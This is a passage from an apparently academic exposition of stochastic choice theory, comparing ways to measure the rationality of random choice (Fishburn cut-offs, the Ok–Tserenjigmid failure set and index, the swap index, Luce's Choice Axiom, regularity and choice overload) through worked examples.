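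Martinetti and colleagues, who keep relative probabilities as degrees of preference instead of cutting them, can use a weaker standard. They require the degree to which z is at least as good as x to be no lower than some combination of the degrees for z against y and y against x. If the combination is the minimum, this is the inequality that Fishburn's question leads to. If it is the product, the three lunches satisfy the requirement with equality, because ½ × ½ = ¼. Their theorem for the product covers any P in which the odds between two options are the same in every menu and the more likely of the two never becomes the less likely. So Luce's chooser is fully rational by degrees but fails to maximise utility at some of the cuts. This failure is hard to hold against her, because both verdicts are about the same behaviour.

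### Three conditions at each cut-off

Ok and Tserenjigmid keep Fishburn's family of choice correspondences but drop the utility function. They call P λ-rational if C_λ selects the unbeaten options under some preorder. By Ribeiro and Riella's theorem, this means C_λ satisfies the Chernoff, Condorcet and No-Cycle conditions, each of which translates into a condition on relative probabilities.

| Condition | What it requires at λ | Where it fails |
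|---|---|---|
| λ-Chernoff | if P*(x,T) ≥ λ and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then P*(x,S) ≥ λ | P*(x,S) < λ ≤ P*(x,T) |
| λ-Condorcet | if p*(x,y) ≥ λ for every y in S, then P*(x,S) ≥ λ | P*(x,S) < λ ≤ the lowest p*(x,y) |
| λ-transitivity | if p*(y,x) < λ and p*(z,y) < λ, then p*(z,x) < λ | max{p*(y,x), p*(z,y)} < λ ≤ p*(z,x) |

At λ = 1, the transitivity condition says that if the person chooses x over y and y over z more than half the time, they also choose x over z more than half the time. This is weak stochastic transitivity with strict inequalities.

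Each entry in the last column describes an interval, which is empty unless its lower end is below its upper end. The failure set Λ(P), the union of these intervals over all options and menus, contains exactly the λ in (0,1] at which P is not λ-rational. With finitely many options there are finitely many intervals, so the observer does not have to test every cut-off in (0,1].

In one of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, a customer chooses juice over tea with probability 4/5, tea over coffee with probability 2/3, and coffee over juice with probability 2/3. When all three are available, she chooses juice and coffee with probability 6/13 each and tea with probability 1/13.

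| On offer | Juice | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice and tea | 1 | 1/4 | – |
| Tea and coffee | – | 1 | 1/2 |
| Juice and coffee | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |

The Chernoff condition fails wherever a drink's relative probability rises as the menu grows. Juice's relative probability rises from 1/2 when paired with coffee to 1 on the full menu, and coffee's rises from 1/2 when paired with tea to 1 on the full menu. In both cases the condition fails on the interval (1/2, 1]. Tea's relative probability only falls as the menu grows, so tea causes no failure.

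The Condorcet condition depends on how each drink's figure on the full menu compares with its lowest figure in a pair. Tea's figure is 1/6 on the full menu and at least 1/4 in every pair, so the condition fails on (1/6, 1/4]. Juice and coffee are joint favourites on the full menu, so they cannot make it fail.

Transitivity fails for every λ in (1/2, 1]. Tea has 1/4 against juice and coffee has 1/2 against tea, so any λ above 1/2 makes juice strictly better than tea and tea strictly better than coffee. But coffee has 1 against juice, so juice is not strictly better than coffee. Starting the cycle at another drink gives the same interval.

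Together these give Λ(P) = (1/6, 1/4] ∪ (1/2, 1]. Ok and Tserenjigmid print the Chernoff part of this example as empty, which is an error under their definition, but Λ(P) is unaffected because the cycle covers the same range.

| Cut-off λ | Juice, tea | Tea, coffee | Juice, coffee | All three | Rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/6 | both | both | both | all | yes, all equal |
| above 1/6, up to 1/4 | both | both | both | juice, coffee | no |
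| above 1/4, up to 1/2 | juice | both | both | juice, coffee | yes, juice above tea only |
| above 1/2 | juice | tea | coffee | juice, coffee | no |

The customer is rational at λ = 0.1, irrational at 0.2, rational again at 0.4 and irrational at 0.6. An observer who checked only one cut-off could reach either conclusion.

### The ordering and the index

Ok and Tserenjigmid count P as at least as rational as Q if P is λ-rational at every cut-off λ where Q is, that is, if Λ(P) ⊆ Λ(Q). To rank P and Q when neither set contains the other, they add an index equal to 1 minus the total length of Λ(P). They compare the ordering and the index to the Lorenz ordering of income distributions, which cannot rank two distributions whose Lorenz curves cross, and the Gini coefficient, which can. In the example above, Λ(P) has length 1/12 + 1/2 = 7/12, so the index is 5/12.

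P is maximally rational if Λ(P) is empty, and minimally rational if Λ(P) is all of (0,1]. An index of 1 always means maximal rationality, because Λ(P) consists of intervals that include their upper ends but not their lower ones, so it has positive length unless it is empty.

The same calculation for several people from earlier examples gives the following.

| Person | Λ(P) | Index |
|---|---|---|
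| New York traveller | empty | 1 |
| Juice and two urns of the same tea | (1/4, 1/2] | 0.75 |
| Original canteen customer | (1/9, 3/7] | 0.68 |
| Draws xyz, yzx or zxy equally often | (1/2, 1] | 0.50 |
| Tea rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | (1/8, 2/3] | 0.46 |
| Juice, tea and coffee in a cycle, as above | (1/6, 1/4] ∪ (1/2, 1] | 0.42 |
| Politician with two opposed programmes | (0, 1] | 0 |

The politician violates the Condorcet condition at every λ, because he is as likely to choose the compromise as either extreme in a pair but never chooses it when both extremes are available. The customer with two urns is at least as rational as the one whose probability of choosing tea rises from 0.6 to 0.8, because her interval lies inside the other customer's. The ordering does not rank her against the original canteen customer, whose interval starts and ends lower than hers.

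Low and high cut-offs can expose different inconsistencies. Suppose someone always chooses x over y, y over z and x over z, but from the full menu chooses y one time in twenty and x otherwise. The failure set is (0, 1/19], because the inconsistency appears only when the cut-off is low enough to count y as chosen from the full menu. Now suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability 0.55, and chooses all three with equal probability from the full menu. The failure set is then (9/11, 1], since only a cut-off above 9/11 treats a probability of 0.55 as a strict preference and so reveals the cycle.

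The index is more arbitrary than the ordering, because it gives equal weight to equal lengths of λ, and the theory provides no reason to measure on that scale. In pairs, an observer could describe the same cut-offs by the lowest choice probability at which an option is kept, which is λ/(1 + λ) and runs from 0 to ½. Suppose a person always follows the order x, y, z in pairs, but chooses y from the full menu two times in seven and x otherwise. Λ(P) is (0, 0.4] and the index is 0.6, better than the 0.5 of the person who draws xyz, yzx or zxy. If the other scale is stretched to run from 0 to 1, the scores become 0.43 and 0.67, so the second person now scores higher. The ordering avoids this problem because whether one failure set contains another does not depend on the scale.

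The method also does not distinguish among people who never randomise. All their relative probabilities are 0 or 1, so C_λ is the same at every λ, and they are either maximally or minimally rational. Someone who slips in one menu out of a hundred ranks the same as someone who slips in fifty. Ok and Tserenjigmid call their method useless for this purpose, and suggest a hybrid based on an index by Houtman and Maks (1985), which counts how many menus an observer has to discard before the remaining choices are rational. P would then rank above Q if it needed no more discards than Q at every λ. This separates one slip from fifty, but it compares fewer people, since P must do at least as well as Q even at cut-offs where both are irrational.

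### Moderate stochastic transitivity

If the data cover all pairs and no larger menus, only λ-transitivity can fail. Maximal rationality then has a familiar form. Suppose it holds, and the person chooses x over y and y over z more than half the time. Both p*(y,x) and p*(z,y) are below 1. For any λ up to 1 that exceeds both, λ-transitivity makes p*(z,x) smaller than λ. Letting λ fall towards the larger of the two gives

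p*(z,x) ≤ max{p*(y,x), p*(z,y)}.

The lower the less likely option's relative probability, the higher the other option's probability, so this condition is equivalent to p(x,z) ≥ min{p(x,y), p(y,z)}, the inequality of moderate stochastic transitivity. Conversely, if the inequality holds whenever p(x,y) and p(y,z) both exceed ½, the intervals on which λ-transitivity fails are all empty.

Ok and Tserenjigmid call this version, which leaves out cases where p(x,y) or p(y,z) is exactly ½, almost moderate transitivity. They show that on pairs maximal rationality lies between the full version and the almost version, and call the difference minor. By the argument above, maximal rationality on pairs coincides with the almost version. The New York traveller satisfies the almost version but not the full one. The traveller tosses a coin between Rome and either Paris trip, and never takes full-price Paris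 over the discounted one. With ties included, even weak stochastic transitivity would require the traveller to take full-price Paris at least half the time. So the traveller is maximally rational but fails the weakest of the three standard transitivity conditions, solely because of exact ties.

He and Natenzon adopt a slightly stricter version of the moderate condition, which they also find in Fishburn's 1978 paper. It requires p(x,z) to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. The canteen customer satisfies the usual version but not the stricter one, because her probability of 0.7 for tea over juice only equals the smaller of the other two. Her choices from pairs are still rational at every λ. He and Natenzon add that no finite amount of data could distinguish the two versions.

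Moderate transitivity is much more demanding than the weak form when there are many options. He and Natenzon count the possible orderings of a person's choice probabilities by size, ignoring ties. With three options, the moderate form permits two thirds of the orderings that the weak form permits. This share falls below a quarter with four options and below one in seventeen with five, and it tends to zero as the number of options grows.

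To show that weak transitivity is too weak a condition, they describe a person who chooses x over y and y over z with probability 0.95, but x over z with probability only 0.51. This person satisfies weak transitivity, but the failure set on pairs is (1/19, 49/51], which gives an index of about 0.09. Someone who chooses in a cycle with probability 0.55 violates weak transitivity but has a higher index, 0.82. The higher index makes sense because near-indifference among the three options explains the faint cycle well, while no ranking explains why someone would be nearly certain to choose x over y and y over z but almost equally likely to choose x or z.

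With larger menus in the data, every maximally rational P is still almost moderately transitive, but the converse fails. The customer whose probability of choosing tea rises from 0.6 to 0.8 satisfies moderate transitivity but has an index of only 0.46. Beyond pairs, rationality depends on how the odds between options change as the menu grows. If the odds between a more likely and a less likely option never become more even, the Chernoff condition holds at every λ, because no option's probability can rise relative to the favourite's. If they never become less even, the Condorcet condition holds at every λ, because an option with high enough odds against the favourite in a pair has at least the same odds against it in the larger menu. Both conditions therefore hold at every λ when the odds are constant.

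### Why the ranking may be incomplete

An observer could insist on complete preorders and otherwise use the same method. P would then rank above Q if C_λ were completely rational for P at every λ where it is for Q. The traveller's chosen sets are the same at every λ, and no complete preorder fits them. The traveller would therefore fail at every λ and receive the worst possible rating, the same as someone who goes round a cycle with certainty. Ok and Tserenjigmid call this absurd and reject the method because of it.

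The argument still holds when the choices are not exact coin tosses. If the dollar off makes the traveller choose discounted Paris over Rome 51 times in 100, a complete ranking exists only for λ above 49/51, and the index under this stricter standard is about 0.04.

The story is older than the version with Paris and Rome. He and Natenzon find it in a 1958 paper by Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, about two bundles of goods that are hard to compare, and in an example attributed to L. J. Savage, in which a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony still can't decide when the bicycle has a bell. They also describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time against the one with a similar shape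 and 67 per cent against the one with a different shape, and they split evenly between the two equal ones. For λ between about 0.18 and 0.49, the cut-off leaves the differently shaped rectangle unranked against both of the others, as the traveller does with Rome. These answers are pooled from many people, but the rectangles have areas, and nobody would say that the inmates held incoherent views about size because they found some comparisons harder than others.

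A familiar objection is that choosing by coin toss can leave the traveller worse off. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket for discounted Paris and, after a coin toss, swaps it for Rome. Somebody then offers full-price Paris for the Rome ticket, and another toss favours the swap. Each exchange looked acceptable, but the traveller now holds a ticket strictly worse than the original. People with complete and transitive preferences never lose in this way. But the traveller can avoid the loss by remembering the first ticket and refusing anything worse than it. This requires a policy for sequences of choices, not a decision about how Paris compares with Rome. A choice correspondence describes single choices from menus, and the traveller has nothing to correct in those.

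Requiring completeness would also penalise Luce's chooser. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, she would lose a quarter of a point for the cut-offs between 1/4 and 1/2, where small differences do not count as noticeable. It would be strange to blame her for this, since the observer set the threshold.

### The swap index

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), start from a different idea of what irrationality costs. Their swap index measures the loss of welfare against the strict ranking that fits the choices best. In terms of choice probabilities, it is

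min Σ P(x,S) × (number of options in S ranked above x),

where the sum covers all menus S and all x in S, and the minimum covers all strict rankings. A score of 0 is perfect. The ranking that achieves the minimum also serves as an estimate of what is good for the person.

A fair coin toss between two options gets the worst possible swap score, ½, but a perfect 1 on Ok and Tserenjigmid's index. The two indices also disagree about people who are far from indifferent among all the options. Luce's model with weights of 20, 19 and 18 is λ-rational at every λ, and its swap score over all menus of three options is about 2.41. A person whose pairwise choices follow a cycle with probability 0.7 at each step has a better swap score, at most 2.3, whatever they choose from the full menu, but their index under the Fishburn cut-offs is at most 3/7. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that the swap index is largely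 insensitive to stochastic transitivity. It gives better scores to choices that are close to certain, and a cycle at 0.7 is closer to certainty than a consistent preference at 0.51.

The swap index has the advantage of taking into account how bad a mistake is. Suppose a customer ranks soup, curry, pasta and salad in that order and always follows the ranking, except that one time in twenty she takes something other than soup from the full menu. If it is curry, the swap score is 0.05, and if it is salad, the score is 0.15. Under the Fishburn cut-offs, Λ(P) is (0, 1/19] in both cases, so the index based on them is the same whether she slipped to her second choice or her last.

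Apesteguia and Ballester's swap score can also take account of how much evidence there is, because it weights each choice by its share of the data. In one of their examples, nearly all the observations are of x chosen over y and y over z. A small share α are of z chosen over x, and another share α are of y chosen from all three. With α at one per cent, the best ranking is x, then y, then z, and the swap score is only 0.02. A random choice function records only how often each option is chosen within each menu, not how often each menu is observed. In this example every choice is certain and the choices from pairs form a cycle, so the person is classed as minimally rational because of the one per cent of observations in which z is chosen over x.

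Apesteguia and Ballester also show that, in many models where people make mistakes when choosing, the ranking that minimises the swaps index is the person's true ranking. *The swaps index for consumer choice* (Lu and Netzer, 2023) extends the index to consumers who choose from budgets. At best, the Fishburn cut-offs give a different ranking at each λ, so the swaps index would be more useful to an adviser who has to recommend one option.

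Ok and Tserenjigmid suggest allowing ties in the swap index by taking the minimum over all preorders, and their main concern is computation. With five options there are 120 strict rankings, 541 complete preorders and 6,942 preorders in all. A more basic problem is that a preorder making all options equally good ranks nothing above any choice, so everyone would score a perfect 0. Any workable version must penalize ties, and the penalty then determines how the coin tosser scores. Apesteguia and Ballester describe an extension to indifference in an online appendix, but their main index, and the properties from which they derive it, concern strict rankings.

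The dispute over the coin toss is about whether the person loses anything by it. Someone who prefers tea, but ends up with coffee half the time because they cannot tell the two urns apart by their labels, loses a good deal, and the swap index measures that loss correctly. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee, or cannot rank them, loses nothing by choosing coffee with the same probability. The strict ranking is therefore the right benchmark for a person whose randomness comes from mistakes, but when a person randomises only among options that no other option beats, using it means classifying a harmless way of choosing as the worst possible behaviour.

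## Random choice built from a deterministic rule and a tie-break

A person who tosses a coin between her two favourite lunches chooses in two steps. A deterministic rule C selects the acceptable options C(S) from the menu S, and a random tie-break then picks one of them. Fishburn uses cut-offs to look for a deterministic rule underlying P. Starting from C instead shows which probabilities a consistent person could produce and which features of P come from the tie-break alone.

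### Luce's Choice Axiom and WARP

Luce's model gives every option a positive weight, so every option on a menu has some chance. This is a strong assumption, and the New York traveller, who never takes full-price Paris over discounted Paris, does not meet it. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived his model from this assumption together with the Choice Axiom,

P(x,T) = P(x,S) P(S,T) whenever x ∈ S ⊆ T,

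as if the person first chose the group S from T, with probability P(S,T), and then x from S. In 1977 Luce called the axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality" and compared it to Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which economists usually identify with WARP. Not everyone accepted the comparison, because WARP does not mention probabilities.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, made it exact by dropping the assumption of positive probabilities. They prove that P satisfies the Choice Axiom if and only if

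- its support C_0 satisfies WARP, and
- P(x,S) = P(x,T)/P(S,T) whenever x ∈ S ⊆ T and P(x,T) > 0.

The second condition is the rule for conditional probability. The chance of choosing x from S equals the chance of choosing x from T, given that the choice from T falls in S. Equivalently, a complete preorder determines the acceptable options, and the person then chooses among them by Luce's formula.

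Suppose a customer ranks soup and curry equally at the top, and pasta and salad equally below them. Her tie-breaking weights are 3 for soup, 2 for curry, 3 for pasta and 1 for salad.

| On offer | Soup | Curry | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Curry, pasta, salad | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pasta, salad | – | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Pasta has the same weight as soup, but the weight has no effect until soup and curry have both run out.

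To prove this, suppose the Choice Axiom holds and S ⊆ T contains something the person sometimes chooses from T. Then P(S,T) > 0, so for each x in S, P(x,T) and P(x,S) are both positive or both zero. Hence C_0(S) = C_0(T) ∩ S, which is WARP, and dividing both sides of the axiom by P(S,T) gives the second condition. For the converse, take x ∈ S ⊆ T. If P(S,T) = 0, both sides of the axiom are 0. If P(S,T) and P(x,T) are both positive, the second condition gives the axiom. If only P(S,T) is positive, WARP implies that P(x,S) = 0, so both sides are 0.

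We find the weights by using WARP to sort the options into tiers of equally good ones. In any menu drawn from a single tier, every option has a positive probability, so Luce's original theorem supplies weights for that tier. Applying the second condition with S = C_0(T) gives P(x,T) = P(x,C_0(T)) for every acceptable x, so options in lower tiers don't affect these probabilities.

The Choice Axiom is therefore a probabilistic form of WARP. WARP fixes which options stay acceptable when a menu shrinks, and the axiom also fixes the relative probabilities of choosing them. For someone who never randomises, the two conditions are equivalent.

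The conditional-probability rule is by itself equivalent to the Choice Axiom, although Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe it as weaker. If S contains something the person chooses from T, the probabilities that the rule assigns to such options add up to 1, so nothing else in S can have a positive probability. WARP follows. It is cleaner to divide the Choice Axiom into WARP and the requirement that two options keep the same odds in all menus from which the person sometimes chooses both. Someone who never randomises meets this requirement however inconsistent her choices are, so all the rationality comes from WARP.

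Whether the odds between two options stay constant as the menu changes depends on the tie-break, and a rational person's odds may well vary. When the customer who takes juice one time in five is offered a second urn of the same tea, her odds of choosing the first urn over juice fall from 4:1 to 2:1. This violates the Choice Axiom, although her support satisfies WARP.

A fixed preference combined with Luce weights can arise in more than one way. The person may draw a ranking each time, as in random utility, but use it only to break ties in her fixed preference. P is then a random utility function, and therefore regular. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues obtain the same probabilities as the limit of noisy choice. Each option's probability is proportional to b(x)e^(v(x)/n), where v is its value, b is a bias and n is the amount of noise. Suppose soup has value 1 and bias 3, curry has value 1 and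 bias 2, and pasta has value 0 and bias 5. When n = 1, their probabilities are about 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27. When n = 0.2, pasta's probability is below 0.01, and as n approaches 0 the three probabilities approach 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The bias could reflect habit or the order of dishes on the counter, so the Luce weights need not measure how good the options are.

### When some menus are missing

The theorem assumes data on every menu. Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2025), in *A stricter canon*, point out that the Choice Axiom places no restriction on choices if no recorded menu of two or more options is contained in another. For example, someone who always chooses soup over curry, curry over pasta and pasta over soup satisfies the axiom if the data cover only pairs.

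They replace it with a condition on cycles. A cycle moves from one option to the next until it returns to the first, and each step uses a recorded menu that contains both options. The product of the probabilities of the options left must equal the product of the probabilities of the options reached, with each probability taken from the menu used for that step. For the three lunches, the first product is 1 and the second is 0, so the condition fails. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues prove that, for any collection of menus, the condition holds exactly when a complete preorder and a set of tie-breaking weights generate P.

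If an observer applies the condition only to cycles in which every probability is positive, the weights still exist, but the set of acceptable options can be anything. Echenique and Saito proved this for complete data, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, extended it to any collection of menus. Luce's formula places almost no restriction on the first step, so the observer has to test that step separately.

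### Indifference, indecision and experimentation

Ok and Tserenjigmid put no restriction on the odds and look at the reasons a person might have for randomising. They call P *induced by indifference* if there is a complete preorder such that P(x,S) > 0 exactly when x is best in S under it. This holds if and only if P satisfies weak regularity for all menus and a stochastic version of Sen's property β. Under the β condition, if a person sometimes chooses y from S and sometimes chooses x, another member of S, from {x, y}, she must also sometimes choose x from S.

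P is *induced by lack of strict preference* if there is a possibly incomplete preorder such that P(x,S) > 0 exactly when x is unbeaten in S. Weak regularity is again necessary, but a weaker condition replaces β. If x has a positive probability in a pair with each option that the person sometimes chooses from S, then she must sometimes choose x from S. The New York traveller violates β because she never chooses full-price Paris from all three trips, although she sometimes chooses Rome from them and full-price Paris has an even chance against Rome. She still meets the weaker condition, since she also sometimes chooses discounted Paris from the three, and full-price Paris has no chance against it.

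These two conditions can replace the three in Ribeiro and Riella's theorem. Suppose a person always chooses x over y and y over z. By weak regularity, x is then the only possible choice from all three. If z had a positive probability of being chosen over x, the new condition would imply that z also has a positive probability of being chosen from all three, a contradiction. The person therefore always chooses x over z, as the No-Cycle condition requires.

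Random utility does not guarantee either form. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that a random utility function is induced by lack of strict preference if and only if, for every menu S and every x in S, whenever each ranking the person might draw places some option in S above x, the same option in S is above x in all of them. The politician with two opposed programmes fails this condition because each programme places a different extreme above the compromise.

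Both definitions are weak tests because they use only the support. In one of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, a person chooses x over y 99 times in 100, whether or not z is available, and never takes z when x or y is on offer. The support is the same as for someone who splits evenly between x and y, so P is induced by indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that this person prefers x and that the rare choices of y are due to mistakes or changing moods. Fishburn's cut-offs also imply a preference for x over y for every λ above 1/99.

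In that example the person is rational on either reading, and only the ranking is in doubt. In other cases, looking only at the support can miss serious inconsistency. If every option has a positive probability in every menu, P is induced by indifference, even if the person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x 99 times in 100 each. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat the definitions as necessary conditions. Someone who fails the first must have some reason for randomising besides indifference, but passing it is little evidence that indifference is the reason.

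Their third source of randomness is experimentation, where a person knows what she likes best but occasionally tries something else. P is *compatible with experimentation* if there is a complete preorder under which

- the most probable options in each menu are among the best there,
- a strictly better option is never less probable than a worse one in the same menu, and
- x is strictly better than y if x is more probable than y in every menu that contains both and gives y a positive probability.

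Suppose a customer ranks soup over curry over pasta, and takes the best available lunch nine times in ten and the second best otherwise. Her choices fit experimentation, but a lack of strict preference cannot explain them, because she sometimes takes pasta when only one other dish is available but never when both are. The traveller is the reverse case. Under a complete preorder, even odds between Rome and each Paris trip would mean that all three trips are equally good, but the traveller never takes the full-price Paris trip over the discounted one.

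The table compares these tests with the failure set Λ(P). The fourth person is the customer who tries the second-best lunch.

| Person | Indifference | Lack of strict preference | Experimentation | Λ(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses x over y 99 times in 100 | yes | yes | yes | empty |
| Original canteen customer | yes | yes | yes | (1/9, 3/7] |
| New York traveller | no | yes | no | empty |
| Tries the second best | no | no | yes | (0, 1/9] |
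| Draws xyz, yzx or zxy equally often | yes | yes | yes | (1/2, 1] |
| Politician with a fair coin | no | no | yes | (0, 1] |

The politician satisfies experimentation because he chooses each position half the time from every pair, so the observer can rank all three equally. Under that ranking, the definition does not require him ever to choose the compromise from the full menu. Experimentation uses more of P than the support does, but only the order of the probabilities within each menu, so it cannot detect inconsistencies that depend on how large the differences are.

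### Equal chances and regularity

A tie-break can violate regularity even when C is rational. The simplest case is a person who gives every acceptable option the same chance, so that P(x,S) = 1/|C(S)| for each x in C(S), where |C(S)| is the number of acceptable options. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, prove that P is then regular if and only if C satisfies the Chernoff condition and the following counting condition:

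if S ⊆ T and C(S) and C(T) share an option, then |C(S)| ≤ |C(T)|.

Suppose both conditions hold, and let x ∈ S ⊆ T. If x is not in C(T), then P(x,T) = 0 and regularity holds. If x is in C(T), the Chernoff condition puts it in C(S) too. Since x is in both sets, the counting condition gives |C(S)| ≤ |C(T)|, so P(x,S) = 1/|C(S)| ≥ 1/|C(T)| = P(x,T). For the converse, suppose P is regular and let S ⊆ T. If x is in C(T) and in S, then P(x,S) ≥ P(x,T) > 0, so x is in C(S), which is the Chernoff condition. If x is in both C(S) and C(T), regularity gives 1/|C(S)| ≥ 1/|C(T)|, so |C(S)| ≤ |C(T)|, which is the counting condition.

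Any completely rational C satisfies the counting condition, because if C(S) and C(T) share an option, everything in C(S) is as good as that option and so belongs to C(T). An incomplete preorder may violate it. Suppose a customer strictly prefers soup to pasta and to salad, but cannot rank any other pair of lunches. From curry, pasta and salad, she chooses curry one time in three. When soup is added, she no longer chooses pasta or salad, so she chooses curry half the time. This violates regularity even though her preferences are consistent throughout.

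The Chernoff condition alone does not guarantee regularity. The slides *Regular Stochastic Choice and Diminishing Marginal Utility* (Caliari and Petri, 2023) give an example in which a person accepts x or y when only those two are available, but accepts only x when z is added. Adding z raises the probability of x from one half to 1. The slides also connect the counting condition with diminishing marginal utility. If a person accepts every option whose utility is within a fixed distance of the best option's, the counting condition holds only when her choices fit some concave utility function, under which the utility differences between successive options get smaller towards the top.

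A badly inconsistent rule can also produce regular probabilities. In another of Caliari and Petri's examples, the options are x, y, z and w, and a person accepts exactly two options from every menu of two or more.

| On offer | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Any pair | both |
| x, y, z | x, y |
| x, y, w | x, y |
| x, z, w | x, z |
| y, z, w | y, w |
| All four | x, y |

The Chernoff and counting conditions both hold, so giving each accepted option an equal chance produces regular probabilities. But no ranking explains this person's choices, because they accept z and reject w when x is available, and do the opposite when y is available instead.

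Choosing with equal chances among the remaining options can violate regularity even when a person has a complete and strict ranking, if she doesn't always finish comparing them. Dutta (2020), in *Gradual pairwise comparison and stochastic choice*, describes someone who ranks lottery a over b over c, and who finds a and b easy to compare, a and c harder, and b and c hardest. When only b and c are available, she completes the comparison one time in three and otherwise tosses a coin, so she chooses c with probability 1/3. When a is also available, she always eliminates b first. Four times in five she then stops and tosses a coin between a and c, so the probability of c rises to 2/5.

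The rise occurs because she gives up more often in the larger menu. If she had the same chance of stopping at each stage in every menu, her choices in this example would be regular. Dutta suggests that one comparison might make the next less likely because of fatigue or time pressure.

### Unequal weights

The customer who cannot rank curry may break ties with unequal chances. Under Luce weights, adding soup lowers the probability of curry, or leaves it the same, exactly when soup weighs at least as much as pasta and salad together. If the weights are 10 for soup, 7 for curry and 6 each for pasta and salad, soup weighs less than the 12 of pasta and salad together, so adding it raises the probability of curry from 7/19, about 0.37, to 7/17, about 0.41.

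These weights can come from the same utility that determines which lunches are acceptable. If the customer ignores any lunch with a weight below two thirds of the highest available, she accepts all three lunches when soup is missing, but only soup and curry when soup is available.

Caliari and Petri prove that Luce tie-breaking is regular for every possible set of weights if and only if C is completely rational. With an incomplete ranking, regularity can fail. For example, if full-price Paris has a weight of 9, and Rome and discounted Paris have a weight of 1 each, the traveller chooses Rome over full-price Paris one time in ten, but chooses Rome half the time when discounted Paris is also available. These weights are perverse, though, because the worse Paris trip does much better against Rome than the better one does.

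A more reasonable requirement is that a strictly preferred option always has a larger weight. With this restriction, Caliari and Petri show that every rational C has some weights that make P regular. They number the options so that better ones come later, and give the i-th option a weight of 2^i. Each option then weighs more than all the earlier ones together, so a new option outweighs everything it displaces. For P to be regular under all weights that respect strict preference, C must satisfy the counting condition. Equal chances are the limiting worst case, because they give a better option no more weight than each of the options it displaces.

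Caliari and Petri also consider rules that need not come from a preorder. The person accepts every option whose value is within some tolerance of the best available, and the tolerance may depend on the menu. Option x must have a larger weight than y whenever the person accepts x and rejects y from the same menu. At least one such set of weights makes P regular if and only if C is path independent, which means that shortlisting from two parts of a menu and then choosing from the combined shortlists gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu. P is regular for every such set of weights if and only if C satisfies the Chernoff and counting conditions.

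When all three trips are available, the traveller accepts Rome and rejects full-price Paris. The restriction on weights therefore requires Rome to have a larger weight than full-price Paris, even though the traveller cannot rank the two.

### Choice overload

Choice overload means that people choose worse when they have more options. Researchers often look for it in violations of regularity, but the customer whose chance of taking curry rises is not overloaded. She takes curry more often because soup has replaced two worse lunches. If the weights also measure how good the lunches are, the average value of her lunch rises from about 6.4 to 8.8.

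Caliari and Petri therefore count a violation as overload only if some weights consistent with C make the person worse off on average in the larger menu. For their rules with a menu-dependent tolerance, they prove that overload occurs if and only if C violates the Chernoff condition. When the condition holds, regularity can fail only because the person stops accepting some options in the larger menu, and those options are worse than the ones she still accepts. When the condition fails, she accepts some x from the larger menu that she rejected from the smaller one. Everything she accepted from the smaller menu was better than x, so sometimes choosing x can lower her average.

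Suppose a customer takes only soup when offered soup and curry. When pasta is added, she finds it harder to tell the lunches apart and accepts either soup or curry. If soup has a weight of 10 and curry a weight of 5, the average weight of her choice falls from 10 to about 8.3. Mira Frick modelled this kind of overload in 2016, with people discriminating less finely in larger menus. In 2017, Juan Sebastián Lleras and colleagues proposed a different cause, that people overlook good options in larger menus. Such a customer might take soup from the pair but only curry from the three, because she no longer notices the soup.

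These two causes lead to different choices. The first customer still accepts soup from the larger menu. The second accepts soup and rejects curry in one menu and does the reverse in the other, so no weights are consistent with both choices. Caliari and Petri show that, among the rules with a menu-dependent tolerance, limited attention can explain C only if the Chernoff condition holds, so any overload under these rules must come from poor discrimination.

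The result depends on treating the weights as measures of welfare. If they reflect habit or the order of dishes on the counter, as the bias in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' account may do, the average weight does not measure how well the person has eaten. The definition also classifies a violation as overload if any permitted weights produce a loss, even if this person's own weights do not.

Experimenters commonly measure overload by how often people choose a default, such as buying nothing. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that checking whether the default becomes more common in the larger menu is not enough. In a well-known study of jam, 12 per cent of shoppers bought some when six kinds were on display. If each shopper's liking for each jam were independent of their liking for the others, about 40 per cent should buy from a display of 24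 without overload, so even a large overload effect could leave more than 12 per cent of shoppers buying.

Random utility is a stricter benchmark than regularity. Suppose each of three jams attracts 20 per cent of shoppers when offered alone, and any two together attract 40 per cent. The groups who like each jam cannot overlap, so all three jams together should attract at least 60 per cent. If only 50 per cent buy, the share who buy nothing has still fallen from 60 to 50 per cent, as regularity requires, but Dean and colleagues would count this as overload.

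Caliari and Petri's theorem does not apply directly to such data. If shoppers choose every jam and the default with positive probability in every menu, the support is always the whole menu, and Luce tie-breaking then satisfies both regularity and random utility. A group with different rules could produce the missing sales, but a single person who follows their model could not.

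## What the tests say about standard models

The New York traveller and the politician follow the same procedure. Each has two strict rankings, tosses a fair coin to select one, and chooses the best available option under it. One of the traveller's rankings puts discounted Paris first, full-price Paris second and Rome last. The other puts Rome first, discounted Paris second and full-price Paris last. One of the politician's rankings puts the republican first, the centrist second and the socialist last, and the other is the reverse.

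The failure set Λ(P) contains the cut-offs λ at which no preorder explains C_λ, and the index is 1 minus the length of this set. The traveller's index is 1 and the politician's is 0. The usual transitivity conditions rank them the other way round, because the politician chooses each option in a pair half the time and so satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity, while the traveller violates weak stochastic transitivity.

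### Two rankings

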